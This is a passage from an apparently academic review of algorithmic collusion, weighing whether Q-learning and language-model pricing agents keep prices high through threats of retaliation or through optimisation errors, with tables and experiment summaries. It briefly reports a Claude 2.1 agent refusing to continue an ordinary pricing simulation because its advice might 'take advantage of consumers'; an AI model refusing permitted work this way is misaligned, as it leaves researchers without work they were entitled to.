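The critics describe several ways two agents can reach high prices without any threat. In one, the agents stop exploring too early. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied algorithms that buy and sell a storable good, and applied them to battery operators. The algorithms quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, and Abada and Lambin argue that poor exploration could be the cause.

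Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, work out the mechanism for two agents without memory that choose between cooperating and competing. The agents don't learn to cooperate if they keep exploring at a constant rate forever, but they may never learn to compete if exploration fades too quickly.

In the standard market, for example, a myopic agent without memory might try a price of 1.66 early on, when its rival is charging 1.47, and earn 19.6. Later, both agents drift to 1.925 and each earns 33.75. The agent's table now gives 1.925 a much higher value than 1.66, even though cutting to 1.66 would earn it 41.17. By this time the agent rarely experiments, and each further period at 1.925 reinforces the mistaken ranking.

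Abada and colleagues also ran simulations with agents that remembered the previous period and could therefore punish each other. They let the agents' exploration rate decline to a final value of 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The more the agents explored, the less they cooperated.

This isn't quite decisive, because exploration can also disrupt genuine punishment. A rival that often acts at random can't reliably reward cooperation. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) calculate how often firms can price at random before punishment stops working, in a version of the pricing game with only the Nash and monopoly prices. At a discount factor of 0.95, win-stay lose-shift remains an equilibrium as long as each firm prices at random less than about 29% of the time. Punishment could therefore still work in that game at an exploration rate of 10%, although agents might find it harder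 to learn.

John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes traced high prices to the update rule, which changes the value of one price at a time. They also built agents that calculate what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and update all the values at once. In the example above, such an agent would calculate that 1.66 earns 41.17 against a rival at 1.925, and cut its price. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, myopic agents that learned this way reached competitive prices. So in that market, prices were high because the ordinary agents never calculated what other prices would have earned. But the calculation requires information about demand that a seller may not have.

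Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza found that two agents' errors can reinforce each other. Their agents have no memory and choose between cooperating and competing, which in the pricing game means charging a high or a low price. They update their estimate of the low price's value more quickly than their estimate of the high price's value. When both charge the low price, both earn little, so both lower their estimate of its value until it falls below their estimate for the high price. Because the same pair of prices determines both profits, they tend to switch prices at the same time. They can then alternate between the two prices indefinitely, without either learning how much it would gain by charging the low price while the other charges the high one.

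Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Frontiers*, obtained high prices with bandit algorithms, which keep one profit estimate per price and ignore the rival. Prices rose above the Nash level, sometimes to the monopoly level, when price experiments gave clear information about profit, and settled at the Nash level when that information was noisy.

Better information led to worse mistakes because of how the algorithm, called upper confidence bound (UCB), chooses prices. It always tries the price that could plausibly earn the most, given the data so far, rather than choosing at random. Two identical sellers with nearly identical data therefore try the same prices at the same time. In the standard market, each would learn that a price of 1.473 earns 22.29 and a price of 1.925 earns 33.75. Neither would learn that it could earn 41.17 by cutting its price while the other did not. Noise makes the sellers'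 data differ, so they try different prices and discover the gain from undercutting.

This mechanism depends on sellers using very similar algorithms. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* reports tests of several bandit algorithms, most of which converged to the Nash price. Prices stayed high only when every seller used the same version of an algorithm such as UCB. They fell quickly to the Nash level when sellers used different algorithms, and UCB's high prices largely disappeared with more than three sellers.

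Many of these examples involve agents that can't remember what their rival did. Such examples prove that high prices can arise without threats, but an agent that does remember might still use threats. The critics therefore also had to explain why, after one agent was forced to cut its price, its rival lowered its price too.

### Price wars that follow price rises

Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin repeated the forced-cut experiment in the same market but also made an agent raise its price. The rival responded to the increase with the same kind of price war. A human cartel has little reason to punish a member for raising its price, so the finding suggested that the agents were reacting to any unfamiliar price. The finding isn't conclusive, because a grim trigger also responds to any departure from the agreed price, including an increase.

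den Boer and colleagues go further and construct a pair of strategies that passes the forced-cut test without being a cartel. Again there are only two prices, high (monopoly) and low (Nash). The table shows what each firm does next, depending on what both have just charged.

| Firm 1's last price | Firm 2's last price | Firm 1 charges next | Firm 2 charges next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High |
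| Low | High | Low | Low |
| High | Low | High | High |
| Low | Low | High | High |

If both firms are charging the high price and firm 1 is forced to cut, both charge the low price in the next period and return to the high price in the period after that. Firm 1 earns 36.80 in the period of the cut and 22.29 in the next, a total of 59.09, compared with 67.50 over the same two periods if it had not cut. A researcher would see a price cut, a response that makes the cut unprofitable, and a return to cooperation.

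If firm 2 cuts its price instead, firm 1 never reacts. Firm 2 could charge the low price in every period and earn 36.80 each time, more than the 33.75 it earns by cooperating. By continuing to cooperate, it is making a large and permanent mistake, which an experiment that forces only firm 1 to cut would miss. To detect such cases, researchers need to test both firms and try longer cuts as well as cuts that last one period.

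When den Boer and colleagues trained Q-learning agents in this two-price market, about 43% of 1,000 runs ended with both agents using win-stay lose-shift or a grim trigger. About 4% ended with both always charging the low price, and the rest reached no equilibrium. Yet both agents charged the high price about 75% of the time. Some pairs had learned to punish price cuts, but many of the high prices had another cause.

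They also question whether Q-learning maximises discounted profit, as it is supposed to. At a discount factor of 0.95, the first 165 periods contain all but 0.1% of the discounted profit, and the agents price almost entirely at random then. The collusive profits arrive hundreds of thousands of periods later, so their present value is practically zero. A firm could avoid this by training its agent in a simulation first, provided that what the agent learned there also worked against a real competitor.

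*Less than meets the eye* (2024) makes perhaps the strongest version of the critics' claim. It argues that the agents' simultaneous experiments and slow learning produce both the high prices and the apparent punishments, and that the punishments do not cause the high prices. A study that observes only how prices recover after a cut could not rule this out.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accept that some algorithms charge high prices by mistake. They call collusion *genuine* if the agents avoid cutting prices because they expect retaliation, and *spurious* if the agents are missing a chance to earn more. They argue that which kind arises depends largely on how the agents explore.

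Asker and colleagues had used optimistic initialisation, in which an agent starts with unrealistically high estimates of what every price will earn. Each price it tries earns less than estimated, so it lowers that estimate and tries another. It stops exploring once its estimates match the profits it has seen. In the 2020 experiment, the agents instead started with neutral estimates and explored at random.

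The 2023 study compared the two methods in a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and customers willing to pay up to 2. Agents without memory still reached high prices under optimistic initialisation, but with random exploration they almost always ended up at 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Calvano and colleagues then gave the agents a one-period memory and varied their patience. Agents with optimistic initialisation charged high prices even when they were very impatient, with a discount factor close to zero. Agents that explored at random priced competitively when they were impatient, and earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit when they were patient enough.

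This is good evidence against the broadest version of the optimisation-failure view. If the agents never found the profitable price cut, it's hard to see why they would find it only when future profits didn't matter to them. The evidence is not conclusive, because changing the discount factor also changes how Q-learning agents learn, as the same team noted in 2020. But the critics need to explain why high prices depended so strongly on patience in one group of agents and not in the other.

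Calvano and colleagues reply to Epivent and Lambin that agents can punish price rises and still be genuinely colluding. They admit that such punishment is puzzling and leave it for further research.

### The audit of 1,024 pairs

The 2026 study by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tests the punishment interpretation most thoroughly. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents in the 2020 market, then switched off learning and examined the finished Q-tables. The average price index was 0.67.

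They first confirmed the familiar result. After one agent was forced to cut its price for one period, the rival's price fell in 1,013 of the pairs, and both prices returned to their previous pattern in 1,006. Almost all the pairs therefore responded to a cut in the same way, although den Boer and colleagues had complained that the averages published in 2020 might hide pairs that behaved quite differently.

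Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then made one agent raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival's price fell, on average from about 1.78 to 1.51, and prices recovered as before. They recovered because, with learning switched off, the last two prices determine the next two, so prices must eventually repeat. In 914 pairs, all 225 states led to the same final price or cycle, so prices in those markets would return to their old level after any disturbance.

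Even with untrained pairs, whose tables contained random numbers, prices returned to their old level in 70% of trials, though this took about 14 periods, compared with about 5 for trained pairs. A return to the old price is therefore weak evidence of strategy. The overshooting that impressed Calvano and colleagues is also weaker evidence than it seemed, because prices set from tables like these can fall before they recover even when neither agent aims to deter the other.

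Next, the trained agents faced a scripted opponent that charged a high price and threatened to switch permanently to the Nash price if undercut. Within four periods, 77% of the agents undercut it, and they never cooperated with it again. This is a harsh test, because an agent may have learned to cooperate at a different price and have no useful response to this one. But the result suggests that the agents had not learned a general rule about avoiding price wars.

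The most important calculation compares two kinds of price cut. An agent that cuts its price for one period and then returns to its old strategy gains 3.5 at first but loses 20.8 in later discounted profit, with profits scaled to the standard market's hundred customers. That cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated the best possible plan against each rival's actual table, allowing for all the rival's responses. This plan raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response.

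Such a plan can succeed where a simple price cut fails because it needn't stop after one period or return to the old strategy. The rivals' reactions to unfamiliar prices followed no clear pattern, so a deviating firm may find prices that the rival barely punishes. A real seller couldn't read its rival's table, so 17.5% is an upper limit on what it could gain.

The result is hard to reconcile with the 2020 finding that about half the sessions were in equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that the earlier calculation checked only whether an agent could gain by changing one price and then returning to its old strategy. If so, both results could be right. But the 2020 paper describes a comparison with best responses to the rival's final strategy, which should have found the same profitable plans. Part of the gap may be due to training, which stopped after two million steps in the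 audit but continued until behaviour was stable in the original sessions. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs to the original standard, the best plan still gained 10.4%, but five pairs are too few to be conclusive.

They also paired agents that had trained in different runs. The price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, and it fell just as far when both agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price. Calvano and colleagues had already seen profits fall after re-matching, from 85% of the possible gain to about 20%, but they left learning switched on, and the new pairs returned to high prices in less than a tenth of the original training time. An agent's table therefore sustains high prices mainly with the partner it trained with, although a new pair can reach high prices again if both agents keep learning.

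Whether the original pairs were colluding depends partly on how collusion is defined. By Tran and Yu's broad standard, most of these agents enforced high prices against a one-period price cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that retaliation may discourage such cuts, but their standard is that a punishment scheme must also make the best deviation unprofitable, and almost none of the pairs met it.

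### What the view predicts for language models

An LLM could fail to optimise in simpler ways than a Q-learning agent. Suppose two agents follow the rule "charge double the cost". In the standard market, each charges 2.00, sells 33.3 units and earns 33.33, slightly less than the monopoly profit of 33.75. They look like an almost perfect cartel, but the rule ignores what the rival would do, and either agent could earn about 43.7 in the current period by cutting its price to 1.69.

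The possible errors would leave different traces:

| What goes wrong | How it could keep prices high | What should happen if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed markup | The agent applies a customary percentage to its cost | The price changes with cost, but not with demand or the rival's price |
| Anchoring | A round number or the price ceiling in the prompt pulls the price towards it | The price index changes when the currency or an irrelevant number changes |
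| Search that ends too early | The agent finds a decent profit and never tries a lower price | The price falls when the agent sees what a cut would earn |
| Misread evidence | The agent tried a cut while its rival was also cutting, and blamed its own lower price for the poor profit | The price falls if the agent can experiment against a rival whose price is constant |
| Parallel experiments | Two copies of a model change their prices together and never see the gain from cutting alone | Prices fall when the firms use different models |

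None of these errors involves the future. If they explain the high prices, an agent should charge about the same whether its instructions tell it to value long-run profit or only today's, and whether or not the rival can see its price. An agent with a fixed markup should not react when the rival cuts its price, and forced-deviation tests on LLMs can check this directly. But a reaction would not prove that the agent is punishing the rival, because even a myopic agent charges less when its rival does.

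The view also predicts that prices will fall as models improve. Abada and colleagues found something similar among learning algorithms, where the more sophisticated ones tended not to cooperate. They also tested an actor-critic algorithm, which uses neural networks to learn both a pricing policy and how well that policy performs. It consistently earned more than Q-learning when the two competed, so a firm using Q-learning would have a reason to replace it.

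Calvano and colleagues, however, cite work by Kevin Frick in which actor-critic algorithms learned to collude genuinely, and much faster than Q-learning. Greater skill can help an agent find a profitable price cut, but also learn that cuts lead to price wars. The prediction that greater skill lowers prices is clearest where no rival can retaliate, or where an agent charges more than the monopoly price.

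### What carries over to a pretrained model

Much of the dispute over Q-learning concerns the effects of storing a separate entry for each price in a table. An LLM has no such table. If its record shows profits at 1.55 and 1.70, it can estimate the profit at 1.61 without trying that price. It can also try to calculate what another price would have earned against the rival's last one, a calculation that Asker and colleagues had to build into their agents. It may do this poorly, since its prompt doesn't contain the demand formula.

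The audit's main result doesn't automatically apply to LLM agents either. Prices in a Q-learning market must eventually repeat because there are only 225 states and each leads to exactly one next state. An LLM agent's prompt may include 100 periods of prices and the agent's own notes, and the same prompt can produce different answers. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say that this part of their argument doesn't extend to agents that replace the Q-learning table with a general function, and they leave open whether such agents learn real punishment.

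Re-matching also means something different for GPT-5.2 agents. Q-learning agents from separate runs have different tables, each shaped around a different partner, whereas two GPT-5.2 agents from separate runs are the same model with different notes and price records. GPT-5.2 agents don't need a long period of joint training to reach high prices, so years of mutual adjustment are a poor explanation for those prices. If re-matched GPT-5.2 agents kept their prices high, the cause could equally be a shared strategy or a shared markup rule.

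Insufficient exploration is also a problem for LLM agents. An agent that settles on a price early in a run may never test a lower one while its rival's price is steady, because it isn't forced to experiment the way a Q-learning agent is by its random choices. Parallel experiments may also be a problem, because most studies pair two copies of one model with the same prompt. But an LLM is better able to notice this problem, since it can see from the record that its rival's price changed at the same time as its own.

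The critics' objections to the forced-cut test apply to any pricing agent. A rival's price can fall and recover even if the rival has no punishment strategy, so a convincing test of an LLM would also include forced price rises, longer cuts and cuts by each of the two firms. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also recommend testing agents against unfamiliar partners and scripted opponents. Neither test requires access to a table.

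Q-learning agents and LLMs differ most in the information they start with. A Q-learning agent has no information about markets at first and can learn about price wars only from its own experience. An LLM has been trained on text about undercutting, retaliation and cartels before it sets its first price. It could avoid a price cut because it predicts a price war, even though it has never experienced one. Its training text also covers standard markups and round-number prices, and it could arrive at the same price by copying those.

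## The view that the agents understand threats and punishment

The case that the agents understand threats and punishment starts from the text they were trained on. Fish and colleagues note that about 40% of the training data for GPT-3, a forerunner of GPT-4, came from curated sources such as Wikipedia and books, and the rest from the wider web. OpenAI has disclosed less about later models, but text of this kind very likely includes economics textbooks, news stories about price wars and court papers on cartels.

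The argument also relies on speed. A Q-learning agent in the standard market would update fewer than a tenth of the values in its table in 300 periods, but GPT-4 agents had reached high prices by then, so they can't have followed the slow learning process that critics describe for Q-learning. GPT-4 could also find the best price when it had no competitor, and it knew that undercutting typically sells more. Its reluctance to cut prices therefore needs another explanation, and the obvious candidate is fear of the rival's response.

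The argument from speed works well against the Q-learning explanation but less well against simpler failures to optimise. An agent that applies a fixed markup, for example, could set a high price in the first period. The agents may also know that a price cut would sell more without knowing whether it would earn more, because that depends on a demand formula they never see.

Fish and colleagues do not identify what in a model's training makes it avoid price wars, because researchers can't yet reliably trace an output to particular documents. They point out, however, that if models learn collusive pricing from published antitrust cases and academic papers, every new case against a pricing agent adds to the text that later agents learn from.

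### What would count as understanding

If an agent has strategic understanding, its price should change when its forecast of the rival's reaction changes, unless it counts only today's profit.

In the earlier example, two firms both charge 1.80, and a cut to 1.61 would raise one firm's profit from 32.7 to 36.4 in each period that the rival kept its price at 1.80. If the rival matched the cut from the next period on, both would earn 27.6. The firm that cut its price would then gain 3.7 once and lose 5.1 in every later period, which would lower its total discounted profit if its discount factor were above about 0.42. Three kinds of agent would respond as follows.

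| Agent | Price if it expects the rival to stay at 1.80 | Price if it expects the rival to match a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Patient, with strategic understanding | 1.61 | 1.80 |
| Myopic | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Follows the advice "avoid price wars" | 1.80 | 1.80 |

In an ordinary run, where the rival sees every price and might well match a cut, the patient agent and the advice-follower both charge 1.80. They charge different prices only when a cut is safe, so a researcher who never creates that situation can't tell them apart, however long the run lasts.

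The agents' own words don't settle whether they understand threats either. *The Memory Curse* (2026) includes transcripts of Llama-4-Scout-17B, a model from Meta, playing the traveller's dilemma. In this game two players each name an amount, and the one who names less earns more, so the game rewards a form of undercutting. After a long spell of cooperation, the model wrote in round 121 that its opponent might retaliate, mentioned "tit for tat" (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move) and decided to leave things as they were. *The Memory Curse* treats such passages as explicit awareness of retaliation. That may be right, but the model could also have mentioned tit for tat because the record of play it was given resembled a textbook example.

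Whether a model's choices depart from theory also depends on what the researchers told it. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models cooperated in roughly 89–95% of their choices through round 15 of a repeated game. If they had known that round 15 was the last, theory would have called for them to defect throughout. But the researchers didn't tell them when the game would end, and cooperation can be an equilibrium under that condition, so the same choices may have been good strategy.

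### GPT-4 in two simple games

In simple repeated games, the prompt states every payoff, so an agent can't overlook a profitable move for lack of experiments. The best known of these games, the prisoner's dilemma, has the same structure as a market in which firms can charge only the monopoly price, which corresponds to cooperating, or the Nash price, which corresponds to defecting. A firm that cut its price alone would gain a little and leave its rival with only 11.80.

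Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had GPT-4 and four other models play 1,224 games of various types against each other, then studied two games closely. Each game lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included the number of rounds, the payoffs and the record so far. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 10 points and the other player got none.

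GPT-4 cooperated throughout with a copy of itself. It also played a scripted partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. In the main version, GPT-4 never cooperated with this partner again after the first round. The researchers then varied the game by relabelling the options, changing the points to dollars or coins, or giving it a different story. GPT-4 stayed unforgiving in most of these variations, but it cooperated more often in two that used coins.

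GPT-4's play in the main version looks like a grim trigger. It defected in rounds 2 to 10 against a partner that cooperated in those rounds, earning 90 points instead of the 72 it would have earned by cooperating. But GPT-4 wasn't simply picking the most profitable reply, because it also cooperated in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated, earning 80 points when 100 were available.

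GPT-4 changed its behaviour when it was told what to expect from the other player, as the strategic view requires. When Akata and colleagues told it that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round. When they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes, it went back to cooperating after the other player defected. However, the remark about mistakes might also have worked as a hint to forgive.

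In the other game, the battle of the sexes, two players each choose football or ballet and score only if they choose the same one. Football gives the first player 10 points and the second 7, and ballet reverses this. People often take turns between the two. GPT-4 played against a scripted partner that alternated, but always chose the option that could earn it 10 points. It matched the partner in half the rounds and earned 50 points, when taking turns would have earned 85.

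To test whether GPT-4 had missed the pattern, the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next move. It predicted correctly from round 5 when it was a player, and from round 3 when it was an outside observer of the same game. When they asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, it took turns from round 5.

A model can therefore predict correctly but fail to act on the prediction until something in the prompt connects it to the choice of action. Under the standard pricing prompt, the model writes observations and plans before setting a price, which may help make that connection, but the prompt has no specific question about how the rival would respond to a cut. The check was also easier than the one that matters for pricing. The scripted partner alternated regardless of what GPT-4 did, so GPT-4 didn't have to predict a reaction to its own moves.

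GPT-4 did worst on the test involving the future. Akata and colleagues report that it didn't change its behaviour in the last round, or when they varied the probability that the game would continue. They suggest that it may be unable to plan strategically over the long term. If that was also true of GPT-4 as a pricing agent, it could have retaliated against price cuts, or avoided making them, without weighing later profits against present ones.

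### What newer models do

Later models' choices depend much more on whether they will play the same partner again. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models in the prisoner's dilemma and three related games. When the models played once, they consistently defected, with or without extended reasoning. Cooperation became possible when they played the same partner repeatedly and a weighted coin decided after each round whether to continue. The models justified most of their choices at least partly by self-interest and equilibrium play.

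The comparison keeps each round's payoffs the same and changes only whether anyone can respond later, so it comes close to the myopic control that a pricing test needs. The models may still be repeating learned advice, since textbooks recommend defecting in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma and cooperating in the repeated one. Cooperation also fell drastically when the models met varying partners. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium in that setting too if players can see enough of each other's records, so the models' grasp of deterrence seems weaker outside the familiar two-player case.

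In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, following Akata and colleagues' prompt design. The models behaved alike in competitive games but very differently in games that reward cooperation. The table shows results for three of the models in the cooperation games. Most of these games lasted ten rounds, and the models were told this number.

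| Model | Cooperated after partner cooperated | Cooperated after partner defected | Cooperated in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro behaved most like the strategic agent in game theory. It cooperated more than 54% of the time through round 9 and never in round 10, when its partner could no longer punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 retaliated nearly as reliably but still cooperated in most final rounds, so avoiding punishment can't be its only reason for cooperating. Affonso suggests it may treat cooperation as a goal in itself or not reason backwards from the end. GPT-5 Nano almost always defected, whatever its partner had done.

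These figures are rough, because Affonso ran the largest models only once in each combination of game and scripted opponent. They also aren't enough to tell which punishment strategy a model uses. Affonso likens Claude to tit-for-tat and the Gemini 3 models to a grim trigger, partly because the Gemini models forgive less often, but a player following either strategy exactly would never cooperate right after its opponent defects.

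Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, looked for forecasts inside a model. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, played 250 prisoner's dilemma games against five scripted opponents. After each sentence of reasoning, they stopped the model and measured the probabilities it assigned to each type of opponent and to each move. The probabilities for the opponent's type generally settled before those for the model's own move, which typically settled near the very end of the reasoning. When the model correctly identified an opponent that always cooperated, it usually went on to exploit that opponent.

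They also translated the model's internal activity into the words it was disposed to produce. These often included words about punishment that never appeared in the written reasoning. Words about punishment were more common against tit-for-tat than against opponents that always made the same move. But they were most common against an opponent that chose at random, which can't punish anyone, so they may partly reflect uncertainty about the opponent. The researchers didn't test whether removing these internal signals changed the model's choices.

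The model's beliefs were often wrong. Against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, it identified the opponent correctly only about half the time. Reasoning lowered its probability of making the best move from 0.71 to 0.35. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with a wrong identification, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier, then changed its answer. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a strategy that always defects.

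That mistake lost the model points. Under the prompt's rules, each round had a 70% chance of being followed by another. An agent stuck in mutual defection could expect about 3.3 points from defecting for the rest of the game. It could expect 7 from cooperating instead, because it would get nothing in the first round and 3 in each later one. The model acted on a belief about how its opponent behaved, as the strategic view holds, but the belief was false.

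*SODE* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for reasoning models. They adjusted more to the opponent's strategy than models trained mainly to follow instructions, but they often calculated the expected payoff of a single round and defected, which lowered their own payoffs. A pricing agent that reasoned this way would cut its price too readily, so extended reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to high prices.

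### Managers who keep their prices high

Research on people gives the strategic view some indirect support. Fish and colleagues describe *Minds, models and markets*, a 2024 study by Han, Huffman and Liu that grouped managers' answers to open-ended survey questions about pricing. Managers with high cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while those with lower skills favoured undercutting competitors and overestimated how profitable it would be. In practice, the less skilled managers persistently charged less, got into more price wars and earned lower profits.

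So among these managers, the low price was more often the mistake. The study weakens the assumption that an agent charging a high price must have overlooked something. But it compares different people, and Fish and colleagues point out that cognitive skill might affect prices directly instead of through a manager's views on undercutting. It also doesn't show that a language model reaches a high price by the same reasoning as a skilled manager.

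*Strategic Intelligence* measured how well people solved abstract problems and how well they anticipated competitors, then had them compete for cash in experimental markets. A combination of the two abilities predicted who earned the most. A pricing agent could likewise be good at finding the best price against a given rival but poor at predicting what the rival will do next, or the reverse.

### What the view predicts for pricing

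If two agents in the standard market keep prices high because they expect to be punished for cutting them, their prices should depend on whether punishment is possible and whether it matters to them.

- **A rival that can't respond.** An agent that learns that its rival must stay at 1.80 should cut to about 1.61. An agent that avoids cuts out of habit would stay where it is.
- **No concern for the future.** Telling an agent to count only today's profit should bring its price down towards the best response, and two such agents should end up near 1.473.
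- **Hidden or delayed prices.** The price should fall if the rival can't see a cut, or sees it only after many periods.
- **A known last period.** The agent should cut in that period, as Gemini 3 Pro defected in round 10. If it reasons all the way back, it should price competitively from the start.
- **A new forecast.** Making a price war seem more likely should raise the agent's price, and making it seem less likely should lower it. Fish and colleagues test this by replacing the agents' written plans.
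- **Prices above 1.925.** These should be rare and should disappear as the agent learns, because fear of a price war can't explain them.

The strategic view also predicts that a better model will charge less when its rival can't retaliate, but may keep its price high more reliably when the rival can.

The prediction that an agent will retaliate against a rival's price cut is less certain, because an agent that keeps its own price high to avoid punishment may not have worked out that its rival also needs the threat of punishment to do the same.

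## Whether better optimisers charge lower prices

If high prices result from a failure to optimise, an agent that prices well as a monopolist shouldn't overcharge when it faces a rival, and two capable agents should compete harder than two weak ones. If the threat of retaliation keeps prices high, more capable agents won't necessarily charge less.

### A seller with no rival

Fish and colleagues first tested whether the models could set a price at all. They put each of five models in charge of a single seller and gave it only the opening text that P1 and P2 share. Customers could buy the product or buy nothing, so a given price always earned the same profit. In the standard currency, the best price for such a seller is about 1.80, which earns 55.2 per period. (A single owner of both products in the two-firm market would charge 1.925.)

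Each model had three runs of 300 periods. GPT-4 settled at the best price in all three. It came close within 100 periods, and then earned 99% of the best possible profit in 96% of the remaining periods. Claude Instant also settled on a price in all three runs, but never the best one. GPT-3.5 settled once, again on a wrong price, and Llama 2 Chat 13B couldn't keep to the reply format. Claude 2.1 completed one run, at a wrong price, and refused to continue in the other two. One refusal gave the reason that its advice might "take advantage of consumers", so those two runs are weak evidence of its ability.

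Any price between about 1.74 and 1.86 earns at least 99% of the maximum profit, so an agent can reach that level without finding the exact best price. GPT-4 reliably found this range without the demand formula, and in 12 further runs in June 2024 it reached the best price every time.

Those 12 runs were the control group in an experiment on memory. Fish and colleagues also ran the same GPT-4 seller with its plans file, its insights file, or both erased after every period. It reached the best price in 11 of 12 runs without the plans file, 12 of 12 without the insights file, and 6 of 12 without either. The agents that lost both files could still see up to 100 periods of prices and profits and write notes before choosing a price, but they had no record of their earlier plans or insights. GPT-4's skill at pricing therefore depended partly on its notes. An experiment that changes an agent's notes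 may also change how well it searches for a price, regardless of what the new notes contain.

Fish and colleagues asked their agents whether undercutting typically sells more, partly because John Asker and colleagues had found that Q-learning agents can price quite differently once they know that demand falls as the price rises. P1 agents might therefore have charged more because they didn't know this. Every answer was yes, which makes that explanation unlikely.

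### Good alone, wrong with a rival

The single-seller test rules out the simplest version of the optimisation-failure view for GPT-4, because GPT-4 can find a profitable price when it has its notes. It might still make mistakes when its profit depends on another seller's price.

A lone seller can compare the profits it has earned at different prices and choose the best. If it used the same method against a rival whose price tended to move with its own, it would wrongly conclude that the monopoly price is best, as bandit algorithms can when they experiment in parallel. Two careful agents could therefore both reach the monopoly price without thinking about retaliation. Some of GPT-4's notes read as if it used this method. In period 42, one P1 agent planned to stay between $2.00 and $2.10, which had "proved to be most profitable so far", and did not mention the rival's prices.

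In a trading experiment, Tran and Yu found a clear case of an agent that performed well alone but chose wrongly with a rival. Their traders know what an asset is worth and decide how much to order. Large orders move the price against the trader, so ordering less than the competitive amount is equivalent to charging a high price. The table gives the size of each trader's order per unit of the asset's value. Both models used reasoning.

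| | No rival | One rival | Two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive order (with no rival, the best order) | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| Cartel order | – | 1.06 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

GPT-5.4-nano earned 96% of the best possible profit when it traded alone. When it had rivals, it seems to have followed a crude rule of trading about half as much, regardless of how many there were. With one rival, it ordered even less than a cartel member would, which looks like collusion. But it ordered the same amount with two rivals, although the cartel and competitive amounts are both lower in that case, and its profit was no higher than under ordinary competition.

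GPT-5.5, the stronger model, placed almost exactly the competitive order every time, so the better optimiser did compete harder in this market. However, the traders saw only the total of all orders, including random ones, and could hardly tell whether a rival had stopped cooperating. A capable agent therefore had little reason to hold back under either explanation.

For the pricing game, Tran and Yu designed a harder test than the single-seller one. The agent faces a rival whose price stays at 1.925 and should discover that charging 1.66 earns the most. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b found this price and earned all the available profit. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, earned 68% of that profit and matched the rival's price in many sessions. An agent that suspected the rival might retaliate might have had reason to match its price at first, but it could have learned from a few small price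 cuts that the rival never reacted.

With a live rival, gpt-oss-20b priced near the Nash level. Two Qwen3-32B agents, working from a shorter prompt, had a price index of 0.96 and earned 1.39 times the Nash profit, which is close to the result of a perfect cartel. Qwen3-32B's performance against the fixed rival suggests that it copies high prices because it fails to account for what undercutting would earn, rather than because it is colluding.

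### Prices that no cartel would choose

Prices above the monopoly level are the best evidence that even GPT-4 made mistakes. Fish and colleagues print a plan from period 126 in which a P1 agent recommended staying between $2.32 and $2.33 because "This is where the profit maximizes." If its rival charged about the same, each firm earned 23.4 per period. By cutting its price to $2.20, the agent would have earned 31.3 if the rival stayed put and 28.4 if the rival matched the cut at once. Even an all-out price war would have reduced its profit only to the Nash level of 22.3.

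GPT-4 made the same mistake in the other currencies. When all prices were ten times as high, making the monopoly price $19.25, a P1 agent called $20.80 the "sweet spot". When they were 3.2 times as high, another described $6.75 to $6.95 as optimal, although the monopoly price was $6.16. A third decided never to exceed $7.15 because profits fell above that price. These agents may have raised their prices until profits clearly dropped, then stayed just below that level without testing much lower prices.

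Some plans show a more basic confusion about the task. In period 286, a P1 agent told itself to "Coordinate with the production team" about lowering the cost of each unit. There was no production team, and the agent could not change the cost.

GPT-5.2 has made larger pricing errors than these. In one of Tran and Yu's eight sessions, both firms charged about 2.56, a price index of 2.40, for the last 93 periods. Each earned only 0.61 times the Nash profit, less than it would have earned under ordinary competition. Yet both firms' written plans included a rule for responding if the other cut its price. The price was probably this high because of an error, though the rule may explain why it lasted.

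### Changing the currency

Tran and Yu tested for another kind of error by multiplying every price and cost by ten. This raises the cost of a unit to 10, the Nash price to 14.73 and the monopoly price to 19.25. Customers respond as before and every profit is ten times as large, so the price index of a myopic agent's best price doesn't change.

Multiplying every profit by ten also leaves a cartel's incentives unchanged, so the discount factor needed to deter a cut from the monopoly price is still 0.39. If the price index still changes, the agents must be responding to the size of the numbers.

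Tran and Yu ran the test with six open-weight models, one of them both with and without reasoning. The markups in the table are calculated from the price indices. For comparison, the Nash price is 47% above cost and the monopoly price about 92%.

| Model | Price index, cost of 1 | Price index, cost of 10 | Markup, cost of 1 | Markup, cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.02 | 1.87 | 139% | 132% |
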